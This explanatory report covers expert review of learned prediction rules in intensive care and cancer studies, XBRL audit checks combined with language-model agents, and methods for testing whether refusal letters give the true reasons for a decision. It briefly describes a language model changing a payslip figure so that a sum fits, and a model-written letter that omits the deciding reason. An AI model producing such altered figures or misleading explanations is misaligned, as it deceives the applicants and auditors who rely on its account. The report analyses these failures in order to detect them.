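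RuleFit selected 46 rules, and 25 clinicians rated them: 12 senior physicians, seven physicians in specialist training, four nurses and two respiratory therapists. Their average ratings matched the observed success rates fairly well, with an R² of 0.66. Because *d* divides the gap in ranks by the spread of the ratings, a rule with a smaller gap can count as more disputed. One disputed rule ranked 26th by data and eighth by experts, a gap of 18, and its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.82, so its *d* is about 22. Another ranked 22nd by data and 13th by experts, a gap of nine, but the clinicians agreed closely and the standard deviation was 0.29, so its *d* is about 31.

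Digitale and colleagues refitted the RuleFit model in several ways and compared the results with the original. The brackets contain 95% intervals for the change in AUC.

| Model | Internal AUC | Change | External AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, all 46 rules | 0.817 | – | 0.791 | – |
| Disputed rules penalised | 0.812 | −0.005 (−0.013 to 0.003) | 0.796 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | −0.003 (−0.008 to 0.002) | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
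| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | −0.003 (−0.009 to 0.003) | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | −0.004 (−0.011 to 0.003) | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | −0.008 (−0.015 to −0.001) | 0.797 | 0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | 0.796 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

The pattern resembles the one in the adult study, but the effect is tiny. With a gain of 0.007, the model correctly orders about seven more of every 1,000 pairs of one success and one non-success. Digitale and colleagues consider the gain unlikely to matter clinically. Both hospitals belong to the same health system, so the external test was not very demanding. The researchers had no further dataset for choosing among the variants, so they could only report them all, and the 0.799 is the best of several results on the test data.

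Part of the gain may come from the change of regression method rather than from the experts' review. RuleFit sets its weights with a lasso penalty, whereas the refitted models use ridge regression, which shrinks weights without removing any. The comparison does not include a ridge model with all 46 rules, which would separate the two effects.

#### The most disputed rule

Removing one rule produces most of the external gain. The rule covers children who had been on a ventilator for exactly 12 hours, were less sedated than average, and had no chart entry from 8 to 12 hours earlier ruling out a trial of breathing on their own. In the training data, none of them was successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later, so the rule got rank 1, the lowest chance of success. The clinicians gave it an average of 1.75 on a scale where 1 means a much higher chance than usual and 2 a somewhat higher one,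 which put it at rank 43 of 46. Dividing the rank difference of 42 by the standard deviation of 0.65 gives a *d* of about 65, compared with 38 for the next most disputed rule.

The success rate was 0.2 in the internal test set and 0.4 in the external one, rather than zero, so dropping the rule was sensible. However, the clinicians may have been right by accident. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the 12-hour figure and pictured a child whom doctors already considered ready at that point, when it meant only that the child was still on the ventilator, like nearly everyone else at that stage.

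Another possible explanation for the zero is how the study selected cases. It included only intubations that lasted more than 24 hours, so a child at hour 12 whose tube came out within the next 12 hours would not be in the data. If this explains the zero, we can learn little about these children from it. The rates in the test sets are harder to explain, but they may come from very few children. Each intubation has only one window that ends at hour 12, and the two test sets contain 233 and 263 intubations, some of which the rule's other conditions exclude.

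### Letting experts edit the rules

Experts can also rewrite rules instead of rating them. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) used symptoms that 214 patients recorded in a smartphone app to try to predict unplanned visits to a doctor or hospital. There were 54 such visits. The researchers marked the day of each visit and the three days before it as days that should raise an alarm, which covered 166 of the 16,670 entries, or 1%.

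An expert first wrote rules from experience, such as one stating that fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough together suggest an infection. These rules caught no events. This is a weak test of expertise because it involved one person who had not seen the data, and a rule that needs four particular symptoms on the same day will rarely apply. Trojan and colleagues suggest that the expert's knowledge needed better thresholds from patient data.

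They then used RIPPER, an algorithm that learns if-then rules. It produced no rules when they weighted missed entries and false alarms equally, so they weighted a missed entry ten times as heavily. They tested the resulting rules on 2,500 held-out entries by patients who were not in the training data. The rules caught six of the 32 marked entries and raised 122 false alarms, which gives a recall of 18.75% and a precision of 4.7%. The paper's abstract reports these figures as 19% and 5% "on the entire dataset", which would include the training data. The body of the paper shows that they come from the held-out entries alone.

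That is better than chance, because 128 random alarms would have caught between one and two marked entries. But at the chosen costs, the rules do worse than never raising an alarm. Raising no alarms costs 32 × 10 = 320, while the rules cost 122 + 26 × 10 = 382. The rules become worthwhile only if a missed entry costs more than about 20.3 times as much as a false alarm. Trojan and colleagues mention a ratio of 20 from a study on predicting falls, and even at that ratio the rules would cost slightly more than raising no alarms, 642 compared with 640.

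Two oncologists, both among the authors, reviewed rules that RIPPER had learned from the full dataset. The seven rules that the paper prints caught 56 of the 166 marked entries, a recall of 34%, but this figure *is* in-sample. The oncologists found six of the seven reasonable and useful, and suggested changes to several:

- One rule raised an alarm for patients with low wellbeing whose diagnosis mentioned clip markers. The oncologists wanted it to require nausea, fatigue or pain as well.
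- Another reacted to a slight fever and somewhat reduced wellbeing. They considered this too little for a warning and proposed a blood test for infection first.
- A third concerned patients taking the cancer drug cyclophosphamide who had lost their appetite and felt unwell. Here they suggested treating the side effects, which might make a hospital visit unnecessary.

They also discarded a rule about abdominal pain in patients with metastases, because such pain can have many causes, including constipation. The alternative actions are the most useful part of the review, since an algorithm could hardly have learned them from so few events. Trojan and colleagues tested only one added condition, so whether the edits improve the predictions is mostly unknown. That condition raised precision and lowered recall, as extra conditions usually do.

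### When the experts are wrong

Some disagreements in the adult study were probably the clinicians' mistakes. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise in good condition. They also underestimated the danger of high blood urea and high bilirubin, signs of kidney and liver trouble, although earlier research had linked both to higher mortality. The formula penalises the correct learned rules in these cases just as it does the rules distorted by breathing tubes. If the clinicians all share a mistake, the spread of their answers is small and the penalty is even larger.

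An analyst cannot distinguish the two kinds of disagreement by the ratings alone. They have to find out why each disagreement arose by checking how the variable was recorded, who is in the subgroup, and whether the pattern also appears in data from another place or period. If the rule proves right, the company should keep it and tell the experts. Gennatas and colleagues recommend further research into whether overestimating the risk of old age affects how doctors treat elderly patients.

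Agreement between clinicians and an algorithm can also mislead. In the adult study, the oxygen ratio was the most important variable both for predicting deaths and for explaining the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians relied on it because it shows how well the lungs work, whereas the algorithm used it largely to detect breathing tubes. A rule that uses the ratio can therefore get similar ranks from both and still fail when the hospital changes how it records the ratio.

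### Asking experts the right question

The asthma rule shows why the wording of the question matters. A doctor who knows that pneumonia patients with asthma go straight to intensive care could correctly answer that they are no more likely to die than other pneumonia patients. That answer would match the data, so the dangerous rule would pass review. It is more useful to ask how likely these patients are to die if the hospital sends them home, because the system will influence that decision. There is a similar problem in the paediatric study, where clinicians judged the chance of successful extubation but the data counted every child whose tube stayed in as a non-success. As Digitale and colleagues acknowledge, their model mainly predicts when doctors choose to remove the tube.

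A five-point scale also needs a separate "cannot judge" option. The third most disputed rule in the paediatric study had a rank difference of only 15, but the clinicians agreed closely that the rule had no effect, so dividing by the small spread in their ratings gave it a high score. Some may have meant that the subgroup had an average chance, and others that they could not tell. Asking for a short written reason would also help reveal misreadings such as the one about the 12 hours.

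Experts should rate a rule before they see how well it has performed, as they did in both intensive care studies. Trojan and colleagues showed their oncologists each rule's precision and recall and presented the rules in order of cost, which may have influenced the oncologists' judgment. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), which covers about 20 biases in reading learned rules, warns that even writing "80%" instead of "80 out of 100" may affect how plausible people find a rule.

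A rule's length can also affect how plausible it seems. Fürnkranz (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, found no strong preference for simple rules and, in some domains, a weak preference for longer ones. He relates this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. A reviewer may therefore trust a rule with five conditions even if it rests on only a few cases.

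Experts can rate rules one at a time only if each rule makes sense on its own, which is often not the case in an ordered list. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, give the example of a list that classifies animals with feathers as birds and then any remaining animal with two legs as a chimpanzee. On its own, the second rule would classify birds as chimpanzees. Their method produced five unordered rules for predicting which patients at a Dutch hospital would return to intensive care. One rule uses the number of potassium tests in the first 24 hours. Staff decide how often to test, so a reviewer should ask whether the rule would still hold if their routine changed.

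Caruana and colleagues recommend presenting a model's terms in groups that experts know from their work if there are fewer than about 50, and sorting them by importance if there are many more. Gennatas and colleagues showed their rules in random order, which prevents the same rules from always coming last, when reviewers are tired. A company that reviews payment rules could show them in random order for rating and in familiar groups for the discussion afterwards. It could ask reviewers, "If nobody had checked these payments beforehand, would you expect more or fewer faults among them than among ordinary payments?"

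### What review costs and what it misses

Rating rules takes little time and money. In the adult study, the 15 clinicians took 41 minutes on average to rate 126 rules, or about 20 seconds a rule, and each received 100 dollars. The total was roughly ten hours of work and 1,500 dollars. The paediatric survey took a median of 19.9 minutes for 46 rules, or 26 seconds each. Gennatas and colleagues suggest that rating all 2,000 candidate rules, before the lasso removes most of them, might give better results. At the adult study's speed, this would take each clinician almost 11 hours, and all 15 about 163 hours. Investigating the disagreements takes more time, and refitting the model on new data can produce new rules that also need review.

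It is less clear how many bad rules reviewers overlook, but they cannot object to a rule they never see. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1990s project, it showed lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that all three groups had lower risk because they were treated earlier and more aggressively. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference page of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those problems at the time.

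People also miss errors in models that they can see in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how much of their workings was visible. Participants predicted a model's output more accurately when it had few inputs and they could see its workings. But those who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. The participants judged predictions for single cases, so the result may not apply to experts who review rules without a deadline.

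Neither the intensive care studies nor the cancer study measured how often reviewers accepted a bad rule. An organisation can measure this by planting rules it knows to be false, for example by reversing the conclusions of well-established rules, and counting how many the reviewers reject. It needs to plant quite a few, because if reviewers catch seven of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for their true detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The measured rate is also likely to be too high, because reversed rules are probably easier to spot than a rule like the one about asthma, which is true of the records.

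## Running a financial audit with rules and language models

Reports by listed companies are well suited to studying how to apply expert-approved rules to real accounts, because companies file them in machine-readable form and a public set of rules for checking them already exists.

In the United States, companies file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that attaches a tag to each reported number. The tag records the accounting concept, such as total assets, along with the period, the unit and any breakdown, for example by region. The concepts come from a taxonomy, a published dictionary of accounting terms, and companies can add their own. A filing also contains a calculation file, which lists the items that add up to each total.

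### One check from filing to finding

*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that reports total assets of 100, current assets of 60 and noncurrent assets of 45. Its calculation file defines total assets as current plus noncurrent assets. A checking program looks up the three figures for the same period, multiplies each component by its weight (1 for items to add, −1 for items to subtract) and adds the results to get an expected value of 105. The difference of 5 exceeds the program's tolerance of 0.01, so it records a violation of rule DQC_0126, with the reported value, the expected value and the components.

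The violation shows that the three figures are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Someone may have mistyped the total, tagged assets worth 5 as both current and noncurrent, or left a deduction of 5 out of the calculation file. A second rule can narrow down the cause. XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015) checks, among other things, that assets equal liabilities plus equity. If liabilities and equity add up to 105, the total is probably wrong. If they add up to 100, the error is more likely in a component or in the calculation file. The auditor has a finding about the accounts only after comparing the tags with the printed statement and the ledger.

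This last step matters because many violations are errors in the tagging. XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022), the official text of DQC_0126, includes a sample message about a company that reported an operating cash flow of $16,373,000. The 14 components add up to $117,309,000, but that sum adds a $50,368,000 payment for originating mortgage loans that should be subtracted. Subtracting it brings the sum down to $16,573,000, and reversing the sign of a $100,000 item for restricted stock closes the remaining gap. The reported cash flow was therefore probably right, and the two items were probably tagged with the wrong sign.

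### Keeping false alarms down

The June 2026 version of XBRL US's *Approved Validation Rules* lists 196 rules. Software suppliers build them into their products, so companies can check a report before they file it. Most of the rules are narrow. DQC_0015, for example, lists concepts that should not have negative values.

DQC_0126 deliberately leaves out many cases. Under the general standard, XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1*, software checks a calculation wherever a report contains enough matching figures. This produces a large number of inconsistencies, many of them harmless, for example because a filing repeats only some of an earlier period's figures. DQC_0126 therefore checks only the current period in the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement, and skips statements that use breakdowns. It misses some errors as a result, but the errors it reports are more likely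 to be real.

Rounding also causes false alarms. Suppose a company's current assets are 60.4 million and its noncurrent assets 45.4 million. A report in whole millions would show 60, 45 and a total of 106. The total is correct, but a program with a fixed tolerance of 0.01 would flag it. XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026) avoids this problem for ratios by working out the range that rounding allows. If profit is 105 million and there are 40 million shares, both rounded to the nearest million, earnings per share can range from 104.5/40.5 to 105.5/39.5, or about 2.58 to 2.67, so a reported figure of 2.60 passes.

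### Language models without checking programs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *FinAuditing* whether language models could do this work alone. They collected error messages from the DQC rules and gave 13 models the relevant parts of each filing, about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. In one task, the models had to name the type of error in the relationship between two concepts, and GPT-4o was right in 92% of cases. In another, they had to find a reported value and calculate what it should have been. The best model on this task, the finance model Fino1-14B, was right in only 13.86% of 332 cases.

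The test limited answers to 512 tokens, which is very little for a model that reasons at length before answering, and many answers were not in the required format. When AUDITFLOW repeated the procedure on 1,000 new cases, Fino1-14B got 14.6% right but failed the format check in 69.5%, so it was right in almost half of the cases where the format was valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always used the right format but still got only 7.8% right, mostly because it miscalculated the expected value.

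### How AUDITFLOW divides the work

AUDITFLOW uses ordinary programs for the calculations and language models to decide what to investigate. It first builds two graphs, which are networks of linked items. The taxonomy graph contains the accounting concepts for a given year, with their definitions and relationships. The filing graph contains the company's reported figures, with their periods, units and breakdowns. Links connect each figure to its concept. AUDITFLOW builds both graphs without using a language model.

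The models can query the graphs only through a fixed set of tools. Each tool accepts certain kinds of input, such as a concept and a period, and works as predictably as a rule engine. Some tools look up figures or definitions. Three others are checkers:

- The sign checker looks for negative values where the concept should be positive (DQC_0015).
- The calculation checker compares totals with the sum of their components (DQC_0126).
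- The breakdown checker compares totals with figures split up by region, subsidiary and so on (DQC_0117).

The calculation checker starts at one total and works down through its components and their components. At each level it uses the company's own calculation file if possible and the taxonomy otherwise. If any figure at a level is missing, it skips that level. An "ok" result therefore means the checker found no violation at the levels it could calculate. The output does not list the levels it skipped.

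Two junior agents investigate each case, both running on the same language model. The Compliance Auditor starts from the concept's definition and the rules that apply to it. The Forensic Auditor starts from the reported figures and can compare them with earlier periods, related items and breakdowns. Each agent must normally wait until all three checkers have run before submitting a report, but if it uses up its 20 steps, the system assembles a report from the agent's findings so far without running the missing checks.

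If the two reports differ in their verdict or in the rules they cite, a senior agent, which has no tools, tells the juniors what to look at again, for up to three rounds. The reports can count as agreeing even if the juniors calculated different expected values. In the main version of the system, a junior may report a violation that the checkers missed if it can point to evidence, but it may not discard one the checkers found.

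#### Combining two reports

AUDITFLOW converts each report into three numbers that add up to 1: support for a violation, support for consistency, and an unresolved remainder. The weights are fixed. A report that cites DQC_0126 gets 0.95, 0 and 0.05. A report that found the figure but no violation gets 0, 0.85 and 0.15. If the two juniors still disagree in this way, the system calculates

- violation: 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425
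- consistent: 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425
- unresolved: 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075

It discards the directly conflicting part, 0.95 × 0.85, and scales the three results up so they add to 1. This gives about 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04, and the verdict is "violation".

A report that cites the breakdown rule, by contrast, gets only 0.70 for a violation and leaves 0.30 unresolved. The same calculation then gives 0.26 for a violation and 0.63 for consistency, so a junior who alone reports this violation is overruled. If both juniors cite DQC_0126, support for a violation rises to 0.9975. That score may overstate the evidence, because the second report adds almost nothing if both juniors ran the same checker on the same figures. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the combined score as a probability of being right.

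### Results on 1,000 known violations

The test cases come from 548 filings by 319 companies. In every case, a rule engine had already recorded a violation: 578 of the sign rule, 351 of the calculation rule and 71 of the breakdown rule. An answer counts as correct only if both the reported and the expected value are right. The checkers got 86.7% right without any language model.

| Language model | AUDITFLOW | Single agent with the same tools |
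|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 84.0% | 69.1% |
| Fino1-14B | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.0% | 66.3% |

With Sonnet, the agents corrected 11 of the checkers' mistakes and introduced one new one, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the six models did worse than the checkers alone. Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on a subset of 300 cases without the checkers but with the other tools. Accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1-sol and from 88.7% to 62.0% with Sonnet.

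With Sonnet, the choice of agent made a far bigger difference than the number of agents. On the 300 cases, the Compliance Auditor working alone got 265 right, compared with 266 for the full system and 209 for the Forensic Auditor. The single agent in the right-hand column used the Forensic Auditor's approach, so its low scores are not good evidence that three agents are much better than one. With GPT-6.1-sol, the team helped somewhat, getting 250 right compared with 236 for the Compliance Auditor.

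#### When the agents' judgment helps

The checkers' 86.7% depends on how many concepts the sign checker covers. A narrower version mostly ignored concepts that normally have a credit balance, because some of them can properly be negative, as when a company has accumulated losses. With that version, the checkers alone got 58.8% right. The wider version flagged negative values for these concepts too. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on the 300 cases, with and without letting agents add violations the checkers had missed.

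| | Narrow checker, no additions | Narrow checker, additions allowed | Wide checker, no additions | Wide checker, additions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 73.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.3% | 59.7% | 80.0% | 77.7% |

Two of the models caught much of what the narrow checker missed but added little to the wide one. The third did worse whenever it was allowed to depart from the checkers. An organisation with an incomplete rule set could use a strong model's additions to find which rules are missing, then have experts write and approve them.

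### What a test without compliant filings leaves open

All 1,000 cases are violations, so the test cannot measure false alarms. A program that always answered "violation" would recognise all of them, while AUDITFLOW with Sonnet recognised 94.6%. A simple program could also do well on the stricter measure. In the 578 sign cases, the expected value is the reported value without its minus sign, so a program that only looked up the figure and removed the minus sign should get most of them right.

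The test may also overstate how well a wide sign checker works in practice. Flagging more negative values finds more violations, but the test can't reveal any added false alarms because it includes no compliant filings in which a negative value is correct. The same applies to the violations that agents add. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the wider checker may be less precise.

How much this matters depends on the false alarm rate, which nobody has measured. Suppose 50 of 10,000 reported figures are wrong and the system detects 47 of them. If it also flags 2% of the correct figures, its precision is 19%. If it flags only 0.1% of them, its precision is about 82%. Both versions would get the same score on the 1,000 cases.

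The cases also favour AUDITFLOW's checkers, because a rule engine recorded the violations and supplied the expected values, and the checkers apply versions of the same three rules. The Aethis test of eligibility rules had a similar weakness. The result shows that programs can reproduce the engine's findings much more reliably than most language models can, but not how well any of these systems find errors that the engine misses.

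But general-purpose agents that write their own code are catching up. Wang and colleagues gave four of them the raw files and descriptions of the rules for 100 structurally difficult cases. Without AUDITFLOW's tools, the agents got 76 to 85 right, and the tools added 8 to 12 more. The best, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, went from 85 to 93. These agents succeed partly because they too calculate with programs. An auditor can rerun those programs but has to review a new one for each case, whereas AUDITFLOW's checkers need only one review. None of the agents solved any of the seven breakdown cases, with or without the tools.

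### Scanned documents

XBRL figures are already tagged, but the documents in a mortgage application are mostly scans and PDFs. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Canadian bank BMO that checks such documents against several dozen rules. Text recognition software first converts each page into text that preserves its tables and forms. A language model then classifies each rule as arithmetic or not. For an arithmetic rule, the model writes a formula and a Python interpreter calculates the result. A second call to a language model checks whether the formula fits the rule, and the system can retry up to twice. For all other rules, a language model checks the documents directly.

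One of the paper's examples is a payslip with five deductions: 1,427.28, 4,683.88, 344.28, 660.50 and 617.50. They add up to 7,733.44, but the payslip states 7,633.44. A language model can miss the discrepancy by adding wrongly, or by changing 660.50 to 560.50 so that the total fits. An interpreter prevents the addition error but not the changed number, because the model copies the numbers into the formula itself. AUDITFLOW's tools read tagged values directly from the filing, so this copying error cannot enter their calculations.

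Shu and colleagues tested LAVA on about 1,000 documents and measured how often its answers differed from those of human experts. They then removed parts of the system. The last column gives the results when the model received only images of the pages.

| Share of wrong answers | Full system | Without the arithmetic part | Without the extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | 1% | 1% | 3% |
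| Conditional rules | 3% | 3% | 65% |
| Rules with several steps | 28% | 29% | 67% |
| Simple arithmetic | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Arithmetic with rounding or other conditions | 7% | 56% | 66% |

The arithmetic part matters most when a rule adds conditions, such as rounding to two decimal places or leaving the formula blank if the hourly rate is missing. Since the researchers removed the interpreter and the formula check together, the table does not show how much each contributed. Good text extraction matters for more kinds of rules, and an interpreter cannot correct a misread table.

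Even the full system gets 28% of multi-step rules wrong. One of these rules involves working out which pay period of the year a payslip belongs to from the start date and pay frequency. Ordinary code could calculate this once the model has found the dates, but LAVA classifies each rule as a whole and leaves this one to the language model. Splitting such rules into a reading step and a calculating step would probably help.

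Human experts supplied the correct answers, so LAVA's test does not share the circularity of AUDITFLOW's, but it has other limits. The documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and newer ones may need less help with arithmetic. Shu and colleagues emphasise how costly false alarms are for a bank, but they do not report how many correct documents the system marked as failing. They also told the system each document's type, so the test did not cover the step in which LAVA selects the relevant documents and rules.

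### Rules that only appear in the prompt

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) uses rules in a weaker way. The system answers questions about company filings by searching for relevant passages and giving the best three to Claude Sonnet 4, which can use a calculator, Python and web search. It also has more than 80 rules, one of which defines the current ratio as current assets divided by current liabilities. The Amazon service that An and colleagues tested translated these rules into formal logic.

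However, VERAFI only adds the rules to the prompt, in English and as logical formulas, and tells the model to use them to check its calculations. It never runs the rules, and nothing outside the model tests whether the model made the checks or whether its answer satisfies the rules. The "verified" in the system's full name is therefore an overstatement. The prompt also tells the model not to mention rule numbers or validation details in its answer, so the answer lacks the record of checks that an auditor would want.

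The model answered 52.4% of questions correctly with search alone, 90.4% when it could also use the tools, and 94.7% with the rules in the prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding the tools. The further 4.3-point gain is weak evidence that the rules help. Akinfaderin and Subramanian do not give the number of questions, but they report how often each of six search methods found a relevant passage, such as 61.9%, 38.1% and 14.3%. All six values are multiples of 1/21, which suggests a test of only 21 questions, where 4.3 points is less than one question. In addition, a language model graded the answers, and the two prompts differed in more than the rules.

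### From a tool's output to audit evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets international standards, both require auditors to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. An auditor who relies on a checking program has to judge its output by the same criteria.

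A passed check is relevant only to what it tests. DQC_0126 tests whether the components add up to the total, not whether the assets exist or have the right value. Suppose a company invents 20 million in unpaid customer invoices and includes them in both current and total assets. The figures still add up, and total assets will still equal liabilities plus equity if the company also books the 20 million as profit. The auditor has to find the fraud by other means, such as asking the customers to confirm what they owe.

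Reliability depends partly on the inputs. For an XBRL check, the auditor should confirm that the tagged figures match the accounts under audit. For a system like LAVA, someone should compare the numbers in a sample of formulas with the scanned pages. VERAFI's answers show calculations and sources but not which rules the model applied, so the auditor would have to check the rules separately.

The auditor also needs to know which checks ran, so AUDITFLOW's calculation checker would have to output the levels it skipped before anyone could rely on a clean result. The log should include the version of the rules, because XBRL US warns that a violation found before a rule's effective date, normally 60 to 90 days after approval, does not necessarily mean the filing is defective.

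## Checking the explanations a system gives

An auditor with a complete log can rerun a check, but an applicant whose claim is refused usually has only a letter. European law gives such applicants some right to a real explanation. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit* adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough.

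An "explanation" can mean a rule engine's trace, an estimate of which inputs moved a model's score, or prose written by a language model. A trace can prove that the conclusion follows from the listed facts under the listed rules, and anyone can confirm this by running the engine again. It can't show that a rule matches the law, although a link to the source clause makes that easier to check. It also can't show that the facts are right. If a language model misreads savings of 2,900 euros as 9,200, the trace looks the same as for an applicant who really has 9,200. Some cases have no conclusion to trace. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a rule module that labels a case "indecisive" if no rule applies and "contradictory" if the applicable rules conflict.

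An attribution estimates, after the fact, how much each input moved a learned model's score. Two common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the learned model's outputs for similar cases. SHAP divides the difference between the score and a reference score among the inputs. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers commonly use both to interpret survival predictions for cancer patients.

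Attributions can mislead when a model's output depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose a model scores a payment 1 if the supplier is new and the amount is large, and 0 otherwise. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. For a large payment to a new supplier, the feature added second contributes 1 and the first contributes 0, so each gets 0.5. A reader might conclude that a small payment to the same supplier would score 0.5, but it would score 0. An attribution also describes only the model. For the pneumonia model, it would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not that this pattern made the model dangerous.

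A language model's explanation is a claim that someone has to test, whether it describes the model's own decision or one that a rule engine made. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite one that had no influence.

### Testing a refusal letter

Suppose a city pays a heating allowance under three rules:

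- Monthly income may not exceed 1,500 euros, or 1,800 euros if a child lives in the household.
- Savings may not exceed 8,000 euros.
- The applicant must have lived in the city for at least 12 months.

Lena has a child, a monthly income of 1,620 euros and, according to her file, savings of 9,200 euros. The rule engine refuses her application because of her savings. A language model then writes the letter: "We have refused your application. Your monthly income of 1,620 euros is above the basic limit of 1,500 euros." Both figures are correct, but the letter leaves out her savings, which were the reason for the refusal.

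The tester first compares every fact in the letter with the original documents, since the extracted fields may be wrong. Lena's payslips show 1,620 euros, so the letter passes this check. The tester then changes one fact at a time and reruns the engine.

| Change to Lena's file | Decision | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 1,620 to 1,400 euros | Refused | The cited fact did not decide the case |
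| Savings from 9,200 to 7,000 euros | Approved | A fact missing from the letter did |
| Residence from 30 to 40 months | Refused | Leaving this fact out did no harm |

The changes have to cross a limit. Lowering the savings to 8,500 euros would have left the decision unchanged and hidden the problem. With a rule engine, one run per change is enough. A language model that makes the decision itself may answer differently from one run to the next, so the tester should also run the original case several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model for an explanation can influence its decision, so the request should be the same in every run.

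Next, the tester compares the stated reason with the norm. The limit for a household with a child is 1,800 euros, so Lena's income does not justify a refusal.

In the last test, the city gives caseworkers or applicants a mixture of right and wrong decisions, some with the letter and some without, and counts how many wrong decisions they catch and how many right ones they question. Suppose Lena has savings of 2,900 euros, but the system misread her bank statement as showing 9,200. She would notice the mistake at once if the letter mentioned the 9,200 euros, but she could not detect it from a letter that mentioned only her income.

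### Refusals with several reasons

Now suppose Lena earns 1,900 euros, so her income and her savings each rule her out. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, which could suggest that neither matters. So the tester has to check whether the cited fact would be enough for a refusal if all the others were favourable, and whether changing everything the letter cites would lead to approval. A letter that mentions only her income gives a sufficient reason for the refusal, but if Lena cuts her working hours and applies again, the city will still refuse her because of her savings.

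This letter lacks what Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, calls recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. To check this, a program finds every set of facts that is enough for a refusal but would not be if any fact were removed. Lena has two such sets, one containing her income and the other her savings. The explanation passes only if it cites at least one changeable fact from each set.

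The experiment used four sets of access rules for computer systems and simplified versions of the US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty language models explained refusals that were already decided. When several reasons applied, explanations by open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed in 23% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. Explanations by leading commercial models passed in 92% to 99% of cases, but their average pass rate was 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

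Checking whether the cited reasons were true was no better than chance at finding the failures (AUC 0.49). A language model judge scored only 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct, but 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Another judge scored only 0.67 on the second question, so organisations should test their judge on cases where they can compute the answer.

A simple remedy is to ask the language model for every rule that causes the refusal. Adding one sentence with this request raised pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Having the rule engine compute the reasons and give them to the language model is safer. Three small models that received every reason passed in 95% of cases on average.

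These pass rates overstate how useful the explanations are, because an explanation can pass without including the change that would lead to approval. When Arunkumar V asked the three small models what the person should change, following their advice exactly led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases. The test cases are also combinations of invented facts, so they do not show how often real applicants have several grounds for refusal, and the encoded benefit rules are not up to date with recent statutes. Some applicants cannot change the deciding fact, such as their citizenship, and a good letter would include this.

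### Checking explanations against formalised law

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) automate the comparison with the norm. Their system checks the explanations that Californian counties give for decisions on CalFresh, the state's food assistance programme. They point out that an agency needs such a check even if a rule engine makes its decisions, because the letter explaining a decision is produced separately and can be wrong even when the decision is right.

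The system first splits the regulations into provisions and extracts the important nouns and verbs, such as "gross income" and "exceeds". It merges terms with very similar meanings into a shared vocabulary. OpenAI's o1 language model then translates each provision into a logical rule and stores it with its citation. It also translates the county's explanation into logic, using the same vocabulary. Finally, an SMT solver checks whether the legal rules, the facts, the explanation and the decision can all be true together. If they cannot, the solver returns a small set of conflicting statements, which the system traces back to provisions of the law.

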